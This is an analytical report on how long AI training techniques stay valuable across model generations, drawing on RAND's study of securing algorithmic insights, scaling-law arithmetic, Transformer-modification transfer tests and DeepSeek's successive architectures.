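# How Long AI Training Secrets Last: The Persistence and Compounding of Algorithmic Insights Across Model Generations

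## Algorithmic insights, model weights and what it means for an insight to last

Companies that build large AI models guard both the weights of each model, meaning the learned numbers that make it work, and the techniques they used to build it. Writers on AI security often treat the techniques as the more durable asset, because a developer can reuse a good technique on later models, while a set of weights belongs to a single model. Whether they are right affects which research a company should keep unpublished and how worried a government should be when a rival state obtains that research.

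### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Researchers call the total arithmetic this takes the training compute and measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

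The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, they train a neural network on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of general information but isn't yet adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. They then combine the model with other software, often including a scaffold (the tools, memory and control loop that let a model work as an agent), and deploy it. After release, they keep adjusting the system, usually without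 repeating pretraining.

For most leading models, outsiders can only guess at the details. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception because it publishes everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the laboratory's larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. The paper estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

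At the end of such a project, the developer has a file of weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. The developer also knows how to make the next model. Ettinger and colleagues draw a similar line between a model's final weights and the "model flow", which is the data, code, intermediate versions and dependencies that led to them, and they released all of it. Companies that publish "open-weight" models typically release the weights but keep much of the rest private, and closed companies keep both private.

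A model generation here means a new model trained from a new base. Olmo 3 is therefore a new generation after Olmo 2, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which came from running the reinforcement-learning stage for longer, is an update. The boundary is often much harder to see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A company can therefore sell several markedly better products built on one base, and an outsider who counts version numbers may overestimate the number of generations.

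The same experts say public knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models is limited, in part because developers are protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can't observe the techniques whose lifespans matter most commercially, so the evidence on how long insights last comes mostly from open projects like Olmo and from experiments on small models. That evidence may not reflect what happens in closed laboratories.

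### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The fullest definition comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which published a study of how to protect such secrets in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems materially better in some useful respect, such as how efficiently they run, how well they perform or how easily a company can deploy them. They count both the idea and the practical knowledge of how to implement it, and they sort insights by the point at which developers apply them:

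- **Pretraining and training-time insights** improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer is the standard example: a network design that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the most relevant parts of the input.
- **Post-training insights** improve a base model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use those preferences as the reward for further training.
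- **Inference and deployment insights** make a trained model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. Quantization, for instance, means storing the weights with fewer digits of precision, so that the model needs less memory.

Insights are sorted loosely into these categories. Scaffolds appear under deployment in the definition but under post-training in the study's appendix of examples, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input, is listed as both an architecture and an inference method. This hardly matters for planning defences. It matters a little more for durability, because a network design and a piece of agent software that share a label may not age at the same rate.

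Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count weights, raw data or computing hardware as algorithmic insights. A new method for cleaning web text is an insight, but the text itself is raw data. They also exclude general public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight), unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. They mention in a footnote that someone who obtains a model's weights can sometimes work out some of the insights used to make them.

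Finding an insight can cost far more than the training run that uses it. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, estimated that the compute for the final run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and ablations (experiments that remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes), and that analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Not all of that hardware was used to find techniques, but the cost of the final run is still a poor guide to the cost of finding them. The Allen Institute's figure has the same limit, since it mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already settled on.

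### Technical life and exclusive life

Two of the properties in the RAND study concern what an insight is worth to someone who steals it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other model families, hardware, tasks or kinds of data. Shelf life is how long the insight stays "differentially valuable", meaning that having it is better than not having it.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight's shelf life depends on both whether it stays relevant as the field moves on and whether it stays undiscovered by anyone else. In this report, *technical life* is how long an insight keeps improving new models, and *exclusive life* is how long it stays unknown to rivals.

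An insight's exclusive life and its technical life can differ enormously. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, which ended its exclusive life immediately, but most leading models still use it, so its technical life has lasted nine years so far. The reverse is easy to imagine but hard to document. A laboratory might cure an instability in one training run, tell nobody, and never meet that instability again, leaving it with a well-kept secret that has no value. An insight gives its holder an advantage over rivals only for the shorter of its two lives.

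An insight's technical life depends partly on its transferability. A trick that works on only one model family stops being useful when developers abandon that family, and one that depends on a feature of a particular chip may stop working after the next hardware purchase.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. This range is a judgement from a study that drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts and on a scan of the literature. The study's purpose was to plan defences, and they did not try to quantify the impact of losing any particular insight.

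According to a well-known aggregate estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This doesn't show that insights last, because the same curve could come from a handful of techniques that each kept working for a decade or from a constant turnover of tricks that each worked for one generation. Only the histories of individual techniques can show which happened.

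### Settings and procedures

People sometimes disagree about how long an insight lasts because they disagree about what the insight was. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its model does best when 30% of the training data is computer code. It has learned both a setting, the 30% figure that worked for one model, and a procedure, the method it used to find that figure.

The Allen Institute's work on data shows that a method can stay useful longer than the results it produces. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute chose the proportions of different kinds of data for Olmo 3. The team trained many small proxy models, each on a different mixture, fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the mixture, and then solved for the mixture with the best predicted score. Throughout development, the team kept adding, removing and revising datasets, and each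 change required new proportions, but the three steps stayed the same.

A change of scale can have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) derives a best mixture that depends on the scale of training, so a ratio tuned for one model can be wrong for a bigger one. Settings do sometimes carry over to a larger model. In the *MergeMix* (2026) experiments, a mixture found on a model with 8 billion weights remained effective on one with 16 billion and beat a manually tuned baseline. That is only a doubling in size, so it is weak evidence about larger jumps.

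A thief who copies the procedure can work out the proportions for this year's model, provided they have the chips to train the proxy models, while a copied list gives them only the proportions for last year's.

### Measuring what a technique contributes

Checking whether a technique still works requires a measure of how much it helps. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique. If a model trained with the technique on 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as one trained without it on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the technique doesn't help.

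Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining. They take a model trained with compute C, add the technique, and estimate the compute C′ needed to reach the new score without the technique. The gain is C′ divided by C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply the same idea to training methods and allow the gain to vary with the amount of compute.

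The number is less certain than it looks, partly because it depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. They worked from other people's published results, so many of their values are lower bounds, and they express little confidence in any single one. Still, the measure puts very different techniques on one scale and lets us define technical life fairly precisely, as the time during which a technique's gain in new models stays above 1.

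### The claim under test

The claim is that a technique stays valuable to whoever holds it across model generations, outlasting every model built with it, whereas weights belong to a single model and lose their value when a better one replaces it.

The claim about weights is too simple. Developers update existing weights instead of training from scratch, and they train smaller models on the outputs of strong ones. But the argument depends mostly on the claim about techniques, which can fail in three ways.

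The technique may stop working. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that developers should increase the two in equal proportion, so anyone who had kept the 2020 rule as a trade secret would have been protecting an error. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to the small models used to derive the rule.

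A technique can also keep working but add less once other improvements are in place. Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of several advances one at a time, including the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7-fold. When they combined the same advances in one model, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, just over a third as much. The models were very small, with at most tens of millions of weights, and nobody outside the large companies knows whether the pattern holds at their scale. If it does, a technique that gave a large gain on its own may add much less to a model that already includes later techniques.

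The last possibility is that rivals learn the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model, and give RLHF as an example. They write that an adversary who had obtained the core techniques before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded across every later generation. That would be true only if competitors remained unaware of the method, but researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind described it publicly in 2017, and from then on any developer could use it. RLHF kept improving models for years afterwards, but knowing about it no longer gave any developer an advantage.

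## How a technique's gain changes as training compute grows

A technique's technical life lasts as long as its compute-equivalent gain in new models stays above 1. The training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that Gundlach and colleagues use. A technique's gain in this year's model therefore does not reliably predict its gain in a model two generations later, unless we also know how the gain changes with compute.

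### Deriving the gain from two loss curves

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Researchers call the rest the reducible loss, and they usually find that it falls as a power of the training compute C:

reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

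The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. With α = 0.1, for example, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

Now suppose that a new technique changes the curve to a' · C^(−α'). Take a model trained the old way with compute C, and write C' for the compute that the new technique needs to reach the same loss. Since the losses are equal,

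a · C^(−α) = a' · C'^(−α')

Solving for C' gives C' = (a'/a)^(1/α') · C^(α/α'). The gain is the old compute divided by the new, C/C', so

f(C) = (a/a')^(1/α') · C^(1 − α/α')

Only the last factor depends on scale. If the two exponents are equal, its power is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new technique has the steeper curve, α/α' is below 1 and the gain grows. With a ratio of 0.8, it grows by 10^0.2, or 1.58 times, for every tenfold increase in compute. With a ratio of 1.2, it shrinks to 0.63 of its previous value. For a technique that gives a fourfold gain today, this works out as follows:

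| Ratio α/α' | Gain today | With 10 times the compute | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.3 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the technique stops helping once compute has grown a thousandfold, and beyond that it would make models worse. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it reaches that point in a little under five years.

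A growing gain can also start below 1. If the exponents are 0.08 and 0.10, and the new method's constant is twice the old one's, the two curves cross near 10¹⁵ FLOP. Below that budget the new method is worse, but it gives a gain of about 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 100 at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only on tiny models would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't have an example of it.

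In f(C), C is the compute of the model trained the old way. Researchers often start from the new model instead and calculate how much compute the old method would need to match it, which gives a gain of (a/a')^(1/α) · C^(α'/α − 1). Both versions give the same answer on whether a gain grows or shrinks with compute. But when a gain is above 1 and growing, the second version gives a larger number at the same budget, sometimes several times larger.

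### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss curves for the LSTM and for the Transformer that replaced it. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. The researchers trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, all on samples of C4, a public collection of web text. They put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). They then subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

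In the second and latest version of their paper, the LSTM's exponent is 0.067, and the two Transformers' exponents are 0.089 and 0.093. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Their extrapolation to the training budgets of 2017, when Google published the Transformer, gives a gain of 77. The growth of these multipliers suggests that they are calculated from the Transformer's compute. Calculating from the LSTM's compute, as f(C) does, gives a gain of only about 26 at the same 2017 budget.

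One of the two Transformers is a "retro" model close to the 2017 design, and the other has four refinements: a newer activation function, a newer learning-rate schedule, and newer ways of normalising the signals between layers and encoding each token's position. Their curves have almost the same slope, and the combined gain estimated from the fits is 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as constant.

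It would be safer to call the gain "roughly flat". Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gave a gain of 2.7 for the same four refinements, twice the figure from the curves. The small difference between 0.089 and 0.093, taken literally, would also double the gain over the seven orders of magnitude between 10¹⁵ FLOP and the budgets of 2023. The experiments are too small to distinguish a constant gain from one that grows this slowly. They also tested the refinements together, so growth in one refinement's gain could be masking a decline in another's.

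### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Hoffmann's rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data is a different case, because its gain comes from correcting an error in Kaplan's 2020 rule. Researchers call Hoffmann's rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained with it. Given 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only about 3.5 times more text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the developer would increase both about tenfold.

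Putting too much of the compute into model size does more harm as compute grows, because the reducible loss has one part that shrinks as the model gets larger and another that shrinks as the training data grows. A developer who keeps favoring model size reduces the first part quickly, until nearly all the remaining reducible loss comes from having too little data.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the mistake would waste, rather than training models to measure it. They assume that the Chinchilla loss formula is right, give one imaginary developer the 2020 split and another the best split, and compare how much compute each needs. The gap between the two is what a developer would have gained by knowing the correction in 2020. It shrinks to almost nothing around the model sizes that Kaplan's team had tested, then grows with model size. It stays below tenfold for much of the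 range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers without the correction would have followed the 2020 rule exactly, which real developers may not have done.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the combined gains made training methods 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM by 2023, compared with the aggregate estimate of 22,000 they set out to explain. Because gains multiply, they calculate each technique's share on a logarithmic scale. The move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total on that scale, a combined gain of nearly 1,300-fold. Everything else adds a further factor of about 2.7, roughly the 1.33 from the later refinements multiplied by an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

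Other totals in circulation come from the first version of the paper. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a 6,930-fold gain, with a share "close to 90%" coming from two changes, while MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, puts that share at 91% for the training budgets of 2025. Between the two versions, the total up to 2023 fell by half but the share hardly moved, so the share is a more reliable result than the total.

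### Why the rate of progress depends on the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year with more compute, and discovered nothing new, its models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the models' advantage would stay at the assumed factor of 2, so measured progress by that baseline would be zero.

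This could explain the eight-month halving time, because one very good technique can produce much the same curve as a steady supply of new ones if training compute keeps growing. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from techniques that were already public and became more useful as training compute grew.

A secret's value depends on how much it improves on whatever a rival would use without it. No rival would train a large language model as an LSTM today, so a 1,000-fold gain over the LSTM is not an advantage over any rival. An unpublished technique from 2026 should be compared with the best public method of 2026, and the gain would usually be much smaller.

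### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Training the largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The 2023 budget in the extrapolation is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times more, and the largest training runs today use around 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nobody has trained a large modern LSTM to test this projection, and over that distance a small error in an exponent changes it greatly. If the LSTM's true exponent were a tenth higher than the measured one, and the gap at 10¹⁵ FLOP stayed the same, the projected gain from the two big changes at 2023 budgets would fall from nearly 1,300 to under 200.

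The Transformer's exponent has some outside support. A 2024 study by Porian and colleagues, which used the same tokenizer and similar data, found values between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data, so the exponent is not the same in every setup. For the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier scaling work to compare with. Their 77-fold gain for 2017 is somewhat above two earlier estimates of the same transition, 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

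The LSTM baseline is the weakest part of the comparison because it has a single layer at every size, whereas the Transformers get deeper as they get wider. Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice fairly well for their own experiments, because a one-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried, and earlier research on LSTMs with about 10 million weights also favoured one layer. They also helped the LSTM by removing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This reduced its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test. But the best number of layers rises slowly with size, and Google's 2016 translation system already stacked eight. Projecting a one-layer LSTM to 10²² FLOP therefore compares the Transformer with a model no competent team would have built, which probably exaggerates the gain.

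Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. In an earlier case, a careful choice of settings removed most of the difference between Adam and SGD, an older optimizer that researchers had long believed was much worse for training Transformers.

The gap might, however, have been larger with longer inputs. Every model processed only 128 tokens at a time, about a paragraph, and much of a Transformer's strength lies in using information from far back in a text.

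I am most confident that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, less confident that it had reached a factor in the tens by 2017, and least confident that it had reached the hundreds or thousands by 2023.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary (dense) Transformer uses all of its weights to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many small networks, called experts, so it can have far more weights than a dense model without doing more arithmetic per token.

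Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design. Based on published comparisons, they assume it gives a constant gain of at most 2x, and they leave the question of how the gain scales to later work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that newer studies find a larger gain that grows with compute, and that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understate how much progress depends on scale.

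The compute saved by using a mixture-of-experts model appears to grow with the size of the training run. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion weights. From the fitted curves, they calculate that a well-configured mixture-of-experts model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained on 20 times as much compute. They extrapolate that the saving passes 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

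Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. Their formula predicts a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. To check this, they trained such a model with 0.85 billion active weights and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the arithmetic. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one budget, well above those used to fit the formula, but comparing one pair of models can't confirm how fast the gain grows.

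The two teams disagree about the size of the gain. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues implies a gain of about 4, compared with 20 from Krajewski and colleagues. Their growth rates are closer, at roughly 26% and 15% respectively for each tenfold increase in compute. Both are much slower than in the LSTM comparison, where the gain roughly doubles over the same increase.

Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, predicting that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues trace this to the experiment's design. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the larger models, and short training hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. When the data grows with the model, the mixture-of-experts advantage grows too. A flat gain still has some theoretical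 support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constant in the loss curve rather than the exponent.

A slowly growing gain seems more likely than a constant one. If the gain does grow, the imaginary laboratory that never discovers anything would show progress of about 9% to 16% a year against a dense Transformer, instead of zero. These figures include only arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory for all its experts and time to move data between them, so the saving in money may be smaller.

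### What scale does to the value of an insight

A few techniques give larger gains as training compute grows. The Transformer is the clearest case, followed by the Chinchilla correction and probably mixture of experts. Many others, including the later Transformer refinements, seem to give a small gain that stays about the same. Some lose their benefit at scale, as may happen with certain data filters that help small models.

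A technique's settings can become outdated even as the technique gains value. Tian and colleagues found that with each tenfold increase in compute, the best learning rate for their mixture-of-experts models falls by about 30%, while the best batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, more than doubles. As with data proportions, the formulas for these settings should stay useful longer than the specific numbers, at least near the compute budgets at which the team fitted them.

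A government or company with large computing clusters would get much more than a small group from a stolen technique whose gain grows with compute. Using the first version's figures, Forethought notes that the total gain between 2017 and 2025 is 155-fold, rather than 21,400-fold, if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Nobody outside the closed laboratories can say how many of their secrets grow in value as training compute increases. The laboratories can measure a technique's gain across a much wider range of compute budgets than outsiders can, and the resulting curve is itself a valuable secret. Someone who steals only the technique and a result from one small model can't tell whether the gain will be larger or smaller on the next model. A growing gain also has a drawback for the holder, because rivals can more easily find a larger effect themselves.

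## Architecture changes and optimizers across successive models

A technique can improve later models only if it works outside the experiment in which its inventors first measured it. Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer since 2017, but most widely used models contain few of them. Two teams, five years apart, each tested a large set of these changes under identical conditions. Technical reports from developers, especially DeepSeek, also show which changes they kept from one model to the next.

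### Tests under a shared recipe

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google, 2021) reimplemented more than 40 modifications and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million weights. The team kept the data and nearly all the training settings the same, and held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in the same codebase as the experiments. The last group suggests that some published gains depend on software details. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

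Several of the changes that did well in the tests are still used. DeepSeek's 2026 models use SwiGLU (a newer activation function), RMSNorm (a less compute-intensive way to keep signals within a stable range) and mixture of experts, in networks with up to 7,000 times as many weights. Two versions of a design called Synthesizer also did well, but the DeepSeek models don't use them.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer techniques. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, which leaves 19. Each model had about 1.2 billion weights and trained on 23 billion tokens, and its score was its average accuracy on 12 tasks. To measure how much the score varies by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of about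 0.2 percentage points.

Six modifications scored better than the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six scored worse, and seven showed no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, one or two will often pass such a test by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by 19. Two improvements remained statistically significant. Softpick, which sets small attention values to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its signals, gained 0.7.

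HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained it with three different seeds, and each run broke down within the first 8% of training. They attribute this to the known problem that the variance of a network's signals can grow with depth when it normalises them after adding a layer's output instead of before. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

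The evidence for Softpick is also weaker than it looks. The corrected p-values treat the baseline's spread as known, although it is estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also report a t-test that accounts for this, using three runs each of Softpick and the baseline, and it gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the largest failures is much stronger, because they lie dozens of standard deviations below the baseline.

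Seven changes that beat the baseline at 1.2 billion weights also beat it at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking was very different. The change that ranked first among them at 3 billion had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. All seven comparisons at 3 billion rely on a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would have made every change look good.

The main objection to the Tencent study, and to a large extent the Google one, is that nobody tuned the training settings for each modification. The shared recipe suits the standard design, and a new design may need a lower learning rate or different starting values. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's contribution by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, and its inventors tuned their other settings to that starting value. Under the shared recipe it lost 0.9 points, possibly because the contributions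 grew too slowly.

Narang and colleagues examined this problem for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and according to Zhao and colleagues, 23 still did worse than the baseline. This evidence covers only one technique, which had started a long way behind.

A change that works only after careful tuning can still be valuable, but the tuning is then part of the insight. Someone who stole a description of HybridNorm, without whatever settings might keep it stable, would have a technique that fails at 3 billion weights. The shared-recipe tests measure whether a change helps a developer who adds it to an existing recipe without further tuning. That is a demanding test of whether the change transfers, but it doesn't fairly measure how well the technique could perform at its best.

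### How a small change in loss can hide a large failure

Sigmoid attention had the worst result in the Tencent study. It lowered average accuracy from 48% to 32% but raised validation loss by only 2.4%, so a developer who looked only at loss would have thought it slightly worse than the baseline.

In ordinary attention, softmax converts the relevance scores of earlier tokens into weights that add up to one, so the model can give nearly all the weight to one token when retrieving a particular word. Sigmoid attention converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues' version then divides that number by the input length, 1,024 tokens, so no token can receive a weight above about 0.001. The model can still push the other tokens' weights towards zero, but the information from the token it retrieves arrives at a thousandth of its usual strength.

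This fits the pattern of errors. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from details given earlier, accuracy fell from 42% to almost nothing. Loss is averaged over all tokens, and nearby words are enough to predict most of them. If 1% of tokens required an exact lookup and the loss on each rose by 5.8, the average would rise by 0.058, the gap the team measured.

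The exact size of the failure is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy on each of the other 11 tasks fell by 3 to 8 points. Including the collapse on LAMBADA, the average drop would be at most 11 points, not 16. Their task-by-task description of another failure, SSMax, doesn't match its 6-point average drop either. But even an 11-point drop is very large compared with a 2.4% rise in loss.

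The compute-equivalent gains in the LSTM comparison are calculated entirely from loss, so they could miss damage of this kind. This matters most for changes to attention. AttnRes, which changes how layers pass information to each other, also dropped 6 points, but its loss rose by 13%, so a developer would have noticed the problem immediately.

### What DeepSeek kept and replaced

DeepSeek is a useful case because it publishes detailed reports on successive large models. The table follows five parts of the design.

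| Component | V2 (2024) | V3 (2024) | V3.2 (2025) | V4 (2026) | V4.1-Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Latent attention | Latent attention | Latent attention with sparse selection | Two compressed designs, in alternating layers | One compressed design, with data shared across layers |
| Expert layout | DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeekMoE, minor changes | DeepSeekMoE |
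| Residual connections | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional | Constrained hyper-connections | Constrained hyper-connections, simplified |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW | Mostly Muon | Mostly Muon, modified |
| Multi-token prediction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unchanged | Not in main pretraining |

V3.2 continued from V3's weights, whereas DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from a new base on 45 trillion tokens. The five columns therefore cover four generations.

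The expert layout has lasted longest. DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design with a shared expert that every token uses, in January 2024 and was still using it in September 2026. Its details changed more often. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the function that scores experts, and in the first three layers it assigned tokens to experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a return to the standard layout in every layer.

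Attention changed far more, mainly because models are expensive to run on long inputs. To produce each new token, a Transformer reads the KV cache, which stores data about all the earlier ones. V2's latent attention made each stored entry smaller. V3.2 added a small "indexer" that selects the most relevant entries, so the model doesn't have to process them all. V4 merged the entries of neighbouring tokens, and V4.1-Flash also lets several layers share entries.

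The savings multiply. DeepSeek calculates that the main part of V4.1-Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what it took in the company's first model. At a million tokens of input, this part takes about 0.9 gigabytes instead of roughly 390.

How long these attention techniques lasted depends on how broadly one describes them. Latent attention lasted about two years as a complete design, and V4's pair of compressed designs lasted one generation. But V4 kept the principle of storing one small entry that all parts of the attention layer share, and both V4 and V4.1-Flash kept V3.2's use of an indexer to select entries. An engineer who understood why V3.2's attention code worked would therefore have had a head start on the next two designs, even though a stolen copy of the code would have been out of date within a year.

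These savings also add little to compute-equivalent gain, because the attention changes mostly reduce the cost of running a finished model, not the cost of training it. Their value depends on what customers want. Techniques for shrinking the cache became more valuable when companies began to use models as agents that read very long inputs, which made cache size a bottleneck.

The reports also cannot isolate how much each component contributed. DeepSeek found that the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks with fewer than half as many weights, but it had changed the architecture, the data and the optimizer together. This series of models is therefore good evidence of which techniques DeepSeek still wanted to use, but much weaker evidence of how much they helped.

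### Hyper-connections

In a conventional Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections replace that signal with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them:

X(l+1) = B · X(l) + C · F(A · X(l))

Here X(l) holds the streams before layer l, and F is the layer. The matrix A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other.

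*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek introduced hyper-connections in V4 to replace the conventional residual connections in V3. Zhao and colleagues wrongly state that V3 used hyper-connections, and they suggest that the technique may help only in models of V3's size.

DeepSeek also changed the technique before using it, because its engineers found that training with the original version often became unstable when they stacked many layers. The signal passes through a different B at every layer, so small distortions accumulate. If each B amplified the signal by 5%, then after 61 layers, the depth of V4-Pro, the signal would be about 20 times its original strength. DeepSeek therefore forces every B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to one. Such matrices cannot amplify the signal, no matter how many are multiplied together.

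In the Tencent study, hyper-connections lost 2 points at 1.2 billion weights and broke down during training at 3 billion. This matches DeepSeek's experience with the original version, although Zhao and colleagues used a simplified form with two streams and no learned mixing at the input. Their result doesn't apply to the constrained version, which DeepSeek has now used in models with up to 1.6 trillion weights.

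The original idea has been public since 2024, and the constraint on B made it usable for DeepSeek. In V4.1-Flash, the company changed the technique again so that each layer uses the A that the previous layer calculated. This halves the step's memory traffic when the model runs, with a negligible loss of quality.

### Techniques that developers dropped

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict tokens beyond the next one, and the extra predictions can also speed up text generation. DeepSeek kept it unchanged from V3 to V4 on the grounds that V3 had validated it. For V4.1-Flash, the company left it out of the main pretraining and instead trained a separate drafting module afterwards, keeping the main model's weights fixed.

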